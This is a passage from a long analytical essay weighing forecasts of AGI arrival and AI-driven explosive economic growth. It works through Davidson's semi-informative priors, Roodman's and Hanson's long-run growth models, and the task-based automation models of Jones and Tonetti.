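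Technologies that transformed work and society are rarer. He assumes there have been two so far and, after allowing for faster technological progress in recent times, gets an upper limit of 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures provide the best data, and mathematicians have about a 1 in 170 chance of resolving an open one in a given year, but he considers this class the least relevant. He uses the remaining class to check the method, supposing that scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had an *f* much above 1/100, the method would predict implausibly many successes per decade.

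He settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and calls all these arguments fairly weak. The formula is exact, but its most important input is a judgement that reasonable people could change by a factor of three or more.

### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year may be a poor unit of effort, because thousands of people working on a problem have more chances to solve it in a year than ten people do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Judging mainly by published papers, he assumes that the number of AI researchers grows by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. At those rates, a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 failed years then count as about 159 trials, and the sixteen years to 2036 as about 40. The formula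 gives 40/498, or 8%, double the calendar-year result.

Faster growth can raise this figure only up to a limit, because it implies more failed trials in the past as well as more trials still to come. If the growth rate has been constant since 1956, the chance by 2036 stays below 20% however fast the field grows.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop a single AI system. Computation became about 100 billion times cheaper between 1956 and 2020, and Davidson expected a further hundredfold fall by 2036, along with more spending. One of his methods treats five doublings of computing power as equal to one doubling of total research. Other methods use estimates of the computation a human brain performs by age thirty, or that animal brains performed over all of evolution. Some versions count trials only from the point when developers first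 used about as much computation as a brain performs in two weeks, which excludes nearly all past failures. His average probability across these methods is 15% by 2036. The computing-power analysis is the most speculative part of the exercise, and he admits that the biological estimates depart somewhat from its purpose, which was to ignore the details of AI.

His overall estimate starts with 30% weight on each of the three ways of counting and 10% on AGI being impossible. He then reduces the weight of any version that made AGI very likely by 2020. This gives a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Karnofsky gives the best guess for 2060 as about 13%.

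Karnofsky describes these figures as "not much lower" than his own and infers that the burden of proof is not enormous. That is fair for 2036. But he needs to get from 13% to about 50% for 2060, and from 20% to two-thirds for 2100, so most of his confidence about those dates has to come from evidence about AI itself. The figures are also for AGI, while his forecasts are for transformative AI. He notes that transformative AI could arrive without AGI, which would make it more likely than these figures suggest. AGI could also arrive while growth stays below 30% a year, so the prior for explosive growth could be lower.

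### The calculation in 2026

No AI system yet meets Davidson's definition of AGI, so by the end of 2026 the record contains 70 failed years, with ten left until 2036. With *f* at 1/300, the calendar-year formula gives a 10/379, or 2.6%, chance of AGI by 2036. The chance is 8.4% by 2060 and about 17% by 2100. In the table, the columns for forecasts from 2020 show his results, and the columns for 2026 apply the same formula.

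| *f* | From 2020, counting since 1956 | From 2020, since 2000 | From 2020, since 5000 BC | From 2026, since 1956 | From 2026, since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 12% | 19% | 0.23% | 7.8% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 12% | 0.22% | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 0.22% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.20% | 0.9% | 1.0% |

*Chance of AGI by 2036, with each calendar year as one trial*

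The chance falls from 4.2% to 2.6% almost entirely because fewer years are left. Over a new sixteen-year period, it is still 4.2%. Davidson also calculated in advance that his weighted estimate for 2036 would become 4.6% if 2025 ended without AGI.

The formula's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 has fallen during six years of rapid progress in AI, which the formula leaves out by design. It supplies a default, and anyone who wants to take into account what AI systems can now do has to add that as separate evidence. Updating the versions based on researchers and computing power would also require new forecasts of both. In Davidson's conservative scenario, the largest training run costs $100 million by 2036, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that.

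The start date matters more when *f* is high, because when *f* is low the failures barely change the estimate. The tiny figures for 5000 BC depend on treating a Bronze Age year as equal to a modern one. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, everything before 1956 amounts to only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the central estimate from 2020 is about 3%. Starting from Laplace's 50% would still give 5% to 7%.

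So "people have tried for decades and failed" is a weak argument for a very low probability. To justify a probability of about 1%, a sceptic needs a reason, already available in 1956, to think that AGI would probably take about a thousand years. Such a reason may exist, but the record of failure doesn't provide it.

A more basic complaint is that research does not consist of trials. One reader on the forum LessWrong, responding to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a visual guide to the model, wrote that it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the approach useless. Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it makes little difference. He tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, keeping the chance of success within the first century at about 25%.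 The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred, because success becomes less likely in the early years and more likely later.

This defence works only if, for all we know, just one achievement might remain. Using Laplace's starting point, Davidson finds a 20% chance by 2036 if one is left, but only 0.8% if three independent ones are. A sceptic who can identify several unsolved, unrelated problems therefore has a much better argument than one who only counts the years of failure. The sceptic would have to show that the problems are unrelated, though, since a single advance might solve several at once.

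### Claims to live in exceptional times

Karnofsky ends with an objection to setting the burden of proof very high. Presumably, some people will live in the most important century. He thinks we should be suspicious of any way of reasoning that would reliably lead even those people to conclude that they don't. He makes an exception for overwhelming evidence, but warns against assuming that such evidence will be there when people need it.

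One reply is that most people who claim to live in exceptional times are wrong, so a rule that rejects every such claim will rarely make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that one of 1,000 centuries is the most important, and that people in each century weigh the arguments carefully. They recognise the exceptional century 90% of the time and mistake an ordinary century for it 5% of the time. That produces about 50 false alarms for every 0.9 correct identifications, so people who find the arguments convincing have less than a 2% chance of being right. People who always reject the claim are wrong in only one century out of 1,000.

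Counting mistakes this way treats them all as equally bad. If failing to prepare in the exceptional century does more than about 55 times as much harm as preparing needlessly in an ordinary one, people do better on average by preparing whenever the arguments convince them, even though they will nearly always be wrong. Karnofsky's objection is therefore a good argument against dismissing the claim without considering it, or treating a small probability as zero, but it does not show that the prior should be high. Someone in the exceptional century who starts at 1 in 1,000 and moves to 2% after hearing good arguments has reasoned well, even though they still think their century is very unlikely to be exceptional.

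Karnofsky also suggests judging each claim of great importance by the quality of its arguments and the trustworthiness of the people making it, and he says readers this far into his series are well placed to do so. They may be well informed, but people who keep reading a series about the most important century are probably more sympathetic to the idea than most. *Are we living at the 'hinge of history'?* raises a similar worry that researchers who already believe threats to human survival deserve more attention may unconsciously gather arguments that the present is special.

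The reply about false claims is also much weaker when the claim is only about growth. At most one century can be the most important, so nearly all claims that a particular century is the most important must be false. But growth can change pace in any number of centuries, and the historical record shows how often it has.

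## Which stretch of economic history sets the baseline

How often growth has changed pace depends on how far back one starts counting. Income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year over the last 150 years, and a forecaster who starts there will expect AI to leave that rate about the same. Over the last 10,000 years, world output has grown faster and faster, and projecting that pattern forward gives explosive growth within decades. Both descriptions are broadly accurate, but the short record tracks income per person in the richest countries, while the long one tracks total world output, which also rises with population.

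### A century and a half at 2%

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, puts US growth since 1870 at 1.8% per person a year, which made Americans about fourteen times richer by 2016. Growth stayed close to that trend while they electrified their factories, replaced horses with engines and put computers in their offices. The only real departure was the Great Depression. Growth was less steady in England and in Western Europe as a whole.

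This steadiness is odd, because the forces behind growth kept changing. US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while rich countries put a rising share of their income into research. Hsieh and colleagues, whom Davidson cites, estimated in 2013 that 20% to 40% of recent growth in US output per person came from better use of talent, as women and Black workers entered professions that had excluded them. That gain can happen only once. A sceptic could conclude that growth returns to 2% whatever happens, but a series of one-off gains may instead have happened to offset a decline. We can't tell which is right from the record alone.

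Steady growth over 150 years is weaker evidence of permanence than it looks. If growth had a 1% chance of shifting to a new pace in any given year, 150 years without a shift would still happen about 22% of the time. Yet the same 1% yearly chance would make a shift before 2100 slightly more likely than not.

Nearly all economists who forecast output to 2100 work from the short record. In the statistical models Davidson examined, growth fluctuates around a fixed long-run rate estimated from data since 1900. Growth of 30% would be more than 25 standard deviations from the average, mostly because the models assume a fixed rate. Christensen's 2018 survey of experts on growth has a similar limitation, because the organisers had shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and not the longer record. The average forecast was 2.1% per person a year, and no expert gave even a 10% chance to an average above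 6%. The experts rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

### Ten thousand years of acceleration

The longer record looks quite different. The table shows when world output, in the series Davidson used, first grew faster than each rate, and how long output takes to double at that rate. For comparison, output growing at 2% doubles in 35 years.

| Growth of world output per year | Time to double | First exceeded |
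|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 2,300 years | 5000 BCE |
| 0.3% | 230 years | 1400 |
| 3% | 23 years | shortly after 1900 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | not yet |

A simple equation produces this kind of acceleration:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here *Y* is output, *a* is a constant, and *b* measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by *Y* shows that the growth rate is aY^b. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If *b* is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and growth is hyperbolic.

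Hyperbolic growth has a strange consequence. Suppose *b* is 1, so that each doubling of output also doubles the growth rate and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10, then 5, then 2.5. The series never ends, but its sum never exceeds 40 years, so output becomes infinite at a definite date. In general,

years until output is infinite = 1 / (b × current growth rate)

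In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this equation to 2,000 years of world population and projected that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a day they apparently chose as a joke. Instead, the growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied the idea to world output and added random shocks that push growth up or down at every moment, so each simulation gives a different history of the world. His series starts in 10,000 BCE, with four million people living on about $400 a year each (in 1990 dollars), and ends in 2019 with output of $73.6 trillion. He estimates *b* at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

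In Roodman's model, half of the simulated histories starting from 2019 reach infinite output by 2047. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), his plain-language account, gives a margin of 16 years either way. The chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure assumes the model's equation is correct, which is in doubt. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of growth above 30% and got a median of 2043.

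Neither of them believes output will become infinite. Roodman takes the prediction as a sign that the equation stops working at some earlier point. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that this instability could end in a boom or a disaster.

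The impossibility of infinite output is a weaker objection to the forecast than it first seems, because with *b* at 0.55, growth passes 30% about seven years before output becomes infinite. For growth to rise from 3% to 30%, output would have to increase more than fiftyfold. Anyone who cites physical limits against the forecast has to show that they would bind before growth reaches 30%.

### Where the curve misses

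The model's most serious problems are in its fit to history. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was around the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated this for 1870 and 1913, adding the earlier data each time, and output was again above the 90th percentile. Since 1990, output has been consistently low relative to the simulations. The model treats shocks in different periods as independent, so a long run of high results followed by a run of low ones is evidence against it. Both the Industrial Revolution and the slower growth that followed look like real changes in how the economy worked.

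The model's median growth rate for 2019 was about 7%, while the world economy was growing by about 3%. In the formula, with *b* at 0.55, growth of 7% leads to infinite output in 26 years, but growth of 3% takes about 60. Davidson built a variant that starts from the actual growth rate. Each time output rises by 60%, the variant multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn at random from past changes. Its median date for explosive growth is 2082. Giving recent history more weight moves the median to 2093, with a 15% chance that explosive growth never comes. Much of the difference between a forecast in the 2040s and one near the end of the century therefore comes from assuming that growth will soon jump back to its long-run curve.

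The projected date also moved later as more data were added. When Roodman used only data up to 2000, the median date for infinite output was 2031, 31 years after the data ended. With data up to 2019, it was 2047, 28 years after the data ended.

Another objection is that nobody knows much about output before 1800. Roodman borrows uncertainty ranges for population of 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. McEvedy and Jones, his source for population history, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Moving all the output figures to the top or bottom of these ranges shifts his date by only three or four years, because any series that starts with very slow growth and ends with fast growth will give a similar date.

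That makes the date robust, but it isn't evidence that growth accelerated smoothly in between. Davidson concedes that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. The early figures also mainly reflect population, since average income in the series rises only from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $566 in 1500. When Roodman fitted the model to income per person instead, the median simulated history reached infinity by 6600 BCE.

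Growth clearly accelerated at some point, even without better data to show when. The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, points out that people below a certain income starve, and he estimates that Americans now earn about 100 times that minimum. At a constant 2% a year, a hundredfold rise takes 233 years, so their ancestors would have been starving in the 1790s. Growth must therefore have been much slower for most of history.

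Even if we accept Roodman's model, its forecast depends on when the data start. Davidson refitted the model to shorter and shorter series. The refitted model makes explosive growth by 2100 more likely than not if the data start in 1300 or earlier, but not if they start in 1600 or later.

### A few separate growth regimes

Growth may have moved in sudden shifts, like those in Hanson's 2008 essays, with no single curve describing the whole record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fits three regimes to the data. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming. Under industry it would eventually double every 6.3 years, after a long transition. The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbola, but Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has three.

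Hanson finds that each new regime grew between 150 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If another shift resembled the earlier ones, output would double every one to three weeks. The three ratios agree closely, but three cases are too few to support such a precise forecast, and one of them compares growth in the human hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over hundreds of millions of years.

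The timing of the next growth regime is even less certain. If the industrial regime had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, its successor would have arrived by 1996. World output has also grown more slowly than Hanson projected. It was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he expected the doubling time to fall towards 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

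The estimated chance of another shift in growth regime depends on whether we count years or doublings of output. Two shifts in the 12,000 years since farming began would suggest about a 1% chance of another by 2100, but the next one is overdue if we count how many times output has doubled since the last. The choice of unit also mattered for the history of AI research, where counting researchers gave a higher probability than counting calendar years. Doublings are the better unit if a new regime depends on the economy reaching a certain size, while years may be better if shifts come from rare accidents of history. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

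Davidson also considers researcher Ben Garfinkel's suggestion that the rise in growth between 1500 and 1900 was one slow step. If so, there was no general law of acceleration, and it is a mistake to project one forward. Davidson replies that anyone who rules out explosive growth for this reason must explain why steps happened before but won't happen again. That is reasonable, but anyone who expects another step this century must also explain what would cause it.

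### Why growth stopped accelerating

A good explanation of both growth records would be more useful than a choice between them, and Davidson tries to provide one. He asks whether economics gives a strong reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. His "standard story" extends the steady growth of the last 150 years, his "explosive growth story" extends the acceleration of the last 10,000 years, and his "ignorance story" holds that nobody understands either pattern well enough to rule much out.

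His explanation depends on which inputs to production are what he calls accumulable, meaning that an economy can increase them by producing more. Machines are accumulable because a richer society can build more of them. For most of history people were accumulable too, since more food meant more children survived. More people also had more ideas, and an idea, unlike a plough, can be used by everyone at once.

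Roodman gives an example of why this combination speeds up growth. An economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it invests enough to add one unit of each. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. If the economy invests the same share of this larger output, it adds four units of each input, raising each from two to six. Output then rises ninefold, to 36.

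Around 1880, the feedback loop between output and population broke in the richest countries. As families there became better off, they began to have fewer children (the demographic transition), so more output made people richer instead of increasing their number. Machines and ideas could still accumulate, but Davidson argues that these were not enough to keep growth accelerating, because new ideas become harder to find. Growth settled at a roughly constant rate, sustained by a rising number of researchers. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* notes that models of this kind need an exponentially growing population just to keep growth steady, so the lack of acceleration since 1880 is unsurprising.

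Some independent evidence supports the first half of this account. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500 their ranking by level of technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population. The chance of that happening by luck alone is 1 in 120. But Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain its top rank regardless of population. None of this explains why growth rose so abruptly during the Industrial Revolution.

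Growth may have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century, rather than because families shrank. Davidson thinks the models favour the demographic explanation, because they still produce accelerating growth if population rises with output, even when ideas are as hard to find as recent estimates suggest. He gives about 75% to the view that population growth ultimately drove the recent steady growth in income.

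If a company could build a robot that did any job for less than a human worker costs, a society could again turn extra output into more workers. The explanation for 150 years of steady growth would then predict that steady growth would end. Whether AI would have to do every job or only most of them depends on how automation and bottlenecks are modelled.

If Davidson is right, the short record comes entirely from a period in which people were essential and more wealth could not produce many more of them, so it is weak evidence about AI that replaces its users. The long record is also only indirect evidence about such AI. It suggests whether growth would speed up or slow down, but the speed at which pre-industrial families grew is little evidence of how quickly factories could produce robots.

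The explanation also gives a reason to doubt that 2% growth is the default. If steady growth needs a growing number of researchers, and population growth slows as the United Nations projects, income should grow more slowly later this century. Davidson therefore considers a slowdown the most likely outcome, at about 40%. He gives about 25% to growth staying in its recent range, 8% to a substantial but less than explosive rise, and 30% to at least a decade of explosive growth beginning before 2100.

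In his main text, Davidson claims only that the chance of explosive growth is above 10%, and he says that on another day his 30% might be 15% or 60%. The 30% is mostly the product of a 45% chance that AI can do any remote job by 2080 and a 60% chance that growth would then explode. The first number dates from 2021, and AI progress since then bears directly on it. Someone who now considers such AI almost certain by 2080, and keeps Davidson's second number, should put explosive growth at about 60%. Economic history can inform only the second number.

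### Ten times faster, or three points faster

Benjamin Jones agrees that growth accelerated greatly in the past but still considers 30% growth very unlikely. He disagrees with Davidson mainly about how to measure the acceleration. Davidson says that growth rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise has a precedent. Jones answers that the ratio depends on a starting figure nobody knows. If early growth was 0.03%, the rise was a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would make 300% growth look possible. If it was zero, the ratio is infinite. He argues that we can be fairly confident that growth rose by about three percentage points, and that nothing in history resembles a rise of nearly thirty.

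Davidson replied that an economist applying Jones's rule in 1600 would have found no precedent for growth of 3%, and a similar reply can be made to Ramani and Wang. Davidson also proposed counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which would exclude rates close to zero. His example shows that Jones's rule can fail, but he chose 1600 knowing what came next. An economist who applied the tenfold rule in 1900 would have expected a rise that still hasn't come more than a century later. There are too few large shifts on record to establish whether changes in growth should be treated as additive or multiplicative.

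Jones also notes that growth of 30% a year would make people about 700 times richer after 25 years. Somebody would have to build the equipment needed for that increase and scrap what it replaced, while the owners and workers who stood to lose tried to stop them. Most of the world's people already live in countries that have failed to make full use of existing technology.

Davidson suggested an easier route to 30% growth, which was to bring everyone up to the level of people who already consume goods worth $1 million a year. Average income worldwide is about $10,000, so this would raise output a hundredfold, which takes about 18 years at 30%, and would require few new inventions. Jones objected that this was a different claim. He said poor countries lag behind because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix these. Davidson thought they also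 lag behind because they lack skills, which AI could supply.

Jones and Davidson ended up closer than they began. Jones said that 30% growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than as a sustained rate, and Davidson agreed that the claim becomes less plausible the longer the period lasts. Since Davidson's forecast requires only a little more than ten years of such growth, Jones's point about 25 years of compounding weakens it less than it first appears.

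### The same history, different odds

In 2023 the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu debated a narrower question in *The Great Inflection?*. They asked whether, if AI could do most or all human tasks, growth would be at least ten times the rate of the past century for a decade or more. That means growth of about 20% a year per person, enough to fit some 90 years of normal progress into ten. Besiroglu gives this a 65% chance, close to Davidson's 60% for a similar question, while Clancy gives it 10% to 20%.

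Besiroglu and Clancy accept nearly all the same facts. Besiroglu argues that farming and industry both brought large accelerations, so acceleration is something of a historical norm, and that several East Asian economies have grown by more than 10% a year while catching up with richer countries. Clancy grants this, but points out that a sudden supply of intelligence is not the usual explanation for any of these cases. He adds that electricity and computers left US growth near 2%.

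Besiroglu, like Davidson, answers that those technologies did not replace people, so the number of workers and inventors still depended on births. Clancy finds the distinction less sharp because machines have been taking over human work throughout the 150 years, including mental work such as calculation. The people they replaced moved to other tasks, and growth stayed near 2%. He also noted that a roughly 100-million-fold increase in the computing power used to train AI over the previous decade had not raised growth.

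Clancy's argument is strong if AI takes over tasks at about the pace of earlier machines, because the short record then contains many similar cases. It is weaker if AI takes over most tasks within a few years, which no earlier machine has done. Clancy accepts that much faster automation, or complete automation, could produce explosive growth. His estimate is low because he expects many small obstacles, from licensing rules to the time crops need to grow, to keep automation gradual even after AI can do the work. He also distrusts growth models when they are applied so far outside the conditions they were built to explain. Besiroglu concluded that any probability between 25% and 75% would be a fair reading of the conflicting evidence. Clancy's estimate is below that range, but his doubts about the models apply just as much to a confident forecast that growth will stay at 2% once machines can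 do the work.

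## Why growth models can support either default

Most economists who model AI's effect on growth use a version of the same framework, which treats production as a large set of tasks and automation as the transfer of tasks from people to machines. Some get growth of about 2.5% a year in 2075, while others get growth above 20% a year once AI has taken over about 30% of tasks. Most of the gap comes from a few assumptions about how much tasks depend on one another and how quickly machines take them over.

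### Output as a combination of tasks

In a task model, firms give each task to people or to machines, whichever costs less, and total output combines all the tasks. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is above one, an economy can drop a task entirely and do more of the others. If it is below one, every task is essential, and tasks that improve slowly hold back total output. Economists call these tasks weak links. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle. (He is not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.)

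Suppose an economy has two equally important tasks, cooking meals and serving them, and σ is 0.5. If cooks become ten times as productive while waiters stay the same, output rises by about 80%. If cooks become infinitely productive, output only doubles, because the waiters can't carry any more.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive a general formula for such cases. Split all tasks into a group that AI will do infinitely well, with output Y₁, and the rest, with output Y₂. Total output Y then satisfies

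Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

where a₁ and a₂ are weights for the importance of each group. In a competitive economy, the first term on the right makes up a fraction *s* of the total, where *s* is the share of national income that goes to the first group of tasks. The second term makes up the other 1 − *s*. When σ is below one the exponent is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as Y₁ goes to infinity. The left-hand side therefore falls to 1 − *s* times its old value. Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives

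new output / old output = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US output. With σ at 0.5 the exponent is one, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2% richer. Workers receive about two-thirds of national income, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for cognitive work that people could do remotely on a computer, which makes *s* one-third. With σ at 0.3, doing all of this work infinitely well would raise output by about 19%. Spread over ten years, the gain would add a little under two percentage points to annual growth.

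| Work that AI does infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 0.9% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Half of all labour (33% of output) | 19% | 50% | 89% | 238% |

*One-time gain in output, from the formula*

The gain depends heavily on the choice of σ when AI takes over a large share of the economy. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, used σ = 0.5 for the same example and reported a gain of 50%.

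The 19% figure also leaves out some adjustments that would raise it. The formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed, so the workers whom AI replaces produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain would be about 48%. The formula also holds the number of machines fixed, and machines do the other third of the work. With σ at 0.3, it would therefore give a gain of only 60% even if AI did all human work infinitely well. A country that became 60% richer would presumably build more machines, which would raise the gain further.

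### How essential each task is

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for σ. Economists have rarely measured substitution between tasks directly, but they have often estimated how easily capital replaces labour. One review of those studies argues for an average of 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits on σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on the tasks machines already do and also give them new tasks. The second response makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

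The history of computers also suggests that more computing can't easily make up for less of everything else. If it could, the share of income going to computers should have risen as computing became abundant. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet that share rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0% because the price of computing dropped so far.

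Modellers who expect faster growth draw on much the same research but choose higher values of σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that calibrated models of AI-driven growth generally use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values also come from estimates for capital and labour, so they are probably too high if Jones and Tonetti are right about the upper limit. But the argument doesn't show by how much, and the table shows that a difference of 0.2 can matter a lot.

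### Measuring automation since 1950

Before forecasting, Jones and Tonetti tried to work out how much past growth came from automation. A firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes just as cheap as a worker, so at that moment the switch saves almost nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps getting better much faster than the worker would have. This leads to a simple way of dividing up total factor productivity growth:

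productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people's own improvement at their tasks and any productivity growth from other sources. The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of machines, software and other capital. It appears here because it measures how much of production benefits from the faster improvement of machines.

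To separate these terms, they needed to know what share of tasks machines had taken over at each date. No statistical agency collects this, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, they asked it to list at least 100 tasks that had been essential throughout the period and that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres in a car plant. They then asked what fraction of each task was automated at ten-year intervals, and averaged the answers. For US private business as a whole, the average was 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On these figures, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. In computer manufacturing the rate was 4.2%.

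When machines take over a task, the workers who did it can move to the remaining tasks, so each of those has more labour. With σ at 0.3, a 1.7% fall in the number of human tasks raises the effective amount of labour by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.4%. The effectiveness of labour in private business actually rose by 2.3% a year, so the baseline is about −0.1%. Total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 35%, which implies that machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. In computer manufacturing the gap was 9.5 points.

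These gaps are lower bounds if, as Jones and Tonetti assume, the next tasks to be automated take at least as much labour as the average human task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. They also calculate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth since then. Growth of 2% a year apparently depended on continuing to automate new tasks.

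The automation rate is the weakest part of this estimate. If the true rate were half of what ChatGPT estimated, the lower bound on machines' advantage in private business would fall from 3.6 points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti report this and plan to repeat the exercise many times to get a margin of error. Repetition will show how consistent ChatGPT's answers are, but someone would have to check them against factory records to find out whether it was right about how much of a 1957 car plant was automated.

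### Two futures from the same equations

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research produces ideas, which make machines much better and people slightly better at their tasks. Better machines take over more tasks in ordinary production and in research, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at any given task by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection to fit the low baseline.

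They run this model with two sets of numbers. In "A.I. as a continuation of historical patterns", machines keep the advantage they have had across private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to about 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. In "A.I. as a break with the past", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as those in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

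These figures come from the March 2026 draft, and the authors warn that they may change. In slides presented in May, Charles Jones renamed the faster case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and showed growth reaching 13%. Simulated growth in the faster case starts at 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates make more sense as years counted from a switch to faster automation that hasn't happened yet.

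The long-run outcome depends on the last few tasks. If machines can eventually do everything, output depends only on machines, and growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti also try an intermediate case, in which the share of human tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. With the private-business numbers, growth is nearly the same in all three cases for about 75 years. So if automation continues at its historical pace, no one will be able to tell from this century's growth figures whether an explosion is coming.

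In the intermediate case, the outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures how strongly new ideas raise output and so pay for further ideas. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. If it is below one, growth settles at

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

They calculate a Φ of 2.06 for the break with the past and 0.95 for the continuation. With population growing by 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, although the economy takes a very long time to approach that rate. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9%. The "business as usual" numbers are therefore very close to the boundary between steady and explosive growth.

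They also give an approximate way to estimate Φ from past data:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

If people improve by 0.5%, the automation rate is 1.7%, output grows by 3% and σ is 0.3, the answer is about 1. Changing σ alone to 0.5 raises the answer to 1.3. The same historical record then implies an eventual explosion, though perhaps not a quick one.

Jones draws a less sceptical conclusion from his work than many of its readers do. Conversable Economist, the blog of the journal's managing editor, cites his essay as a reason to expect modest effects on growth for a decade or two. Jones agrees that weak links delay the gains, but thinks AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also warns that weak links may make the risks arrive sooner, because someone who wants to do damage needs to break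 only one link.

### If firms can build workers

The case for a break builds on Davidson's point that if AI could substitute for people, a society could accumulate labour as it accumulates capital. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) offers three arguments for explosive growth on this basis.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument combines AI workers with new ideas. Suppose that doubling all physical inputs, including AI workers, multiplies output by 2^β. If a second identical factory produces as much as the first, β is one and output doubles. The extra output also funds more research. Ideas get harder to find, but estimates for the US economy suggest that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 25%. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than one, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Erdil and Besiroglu think β is well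 above that.

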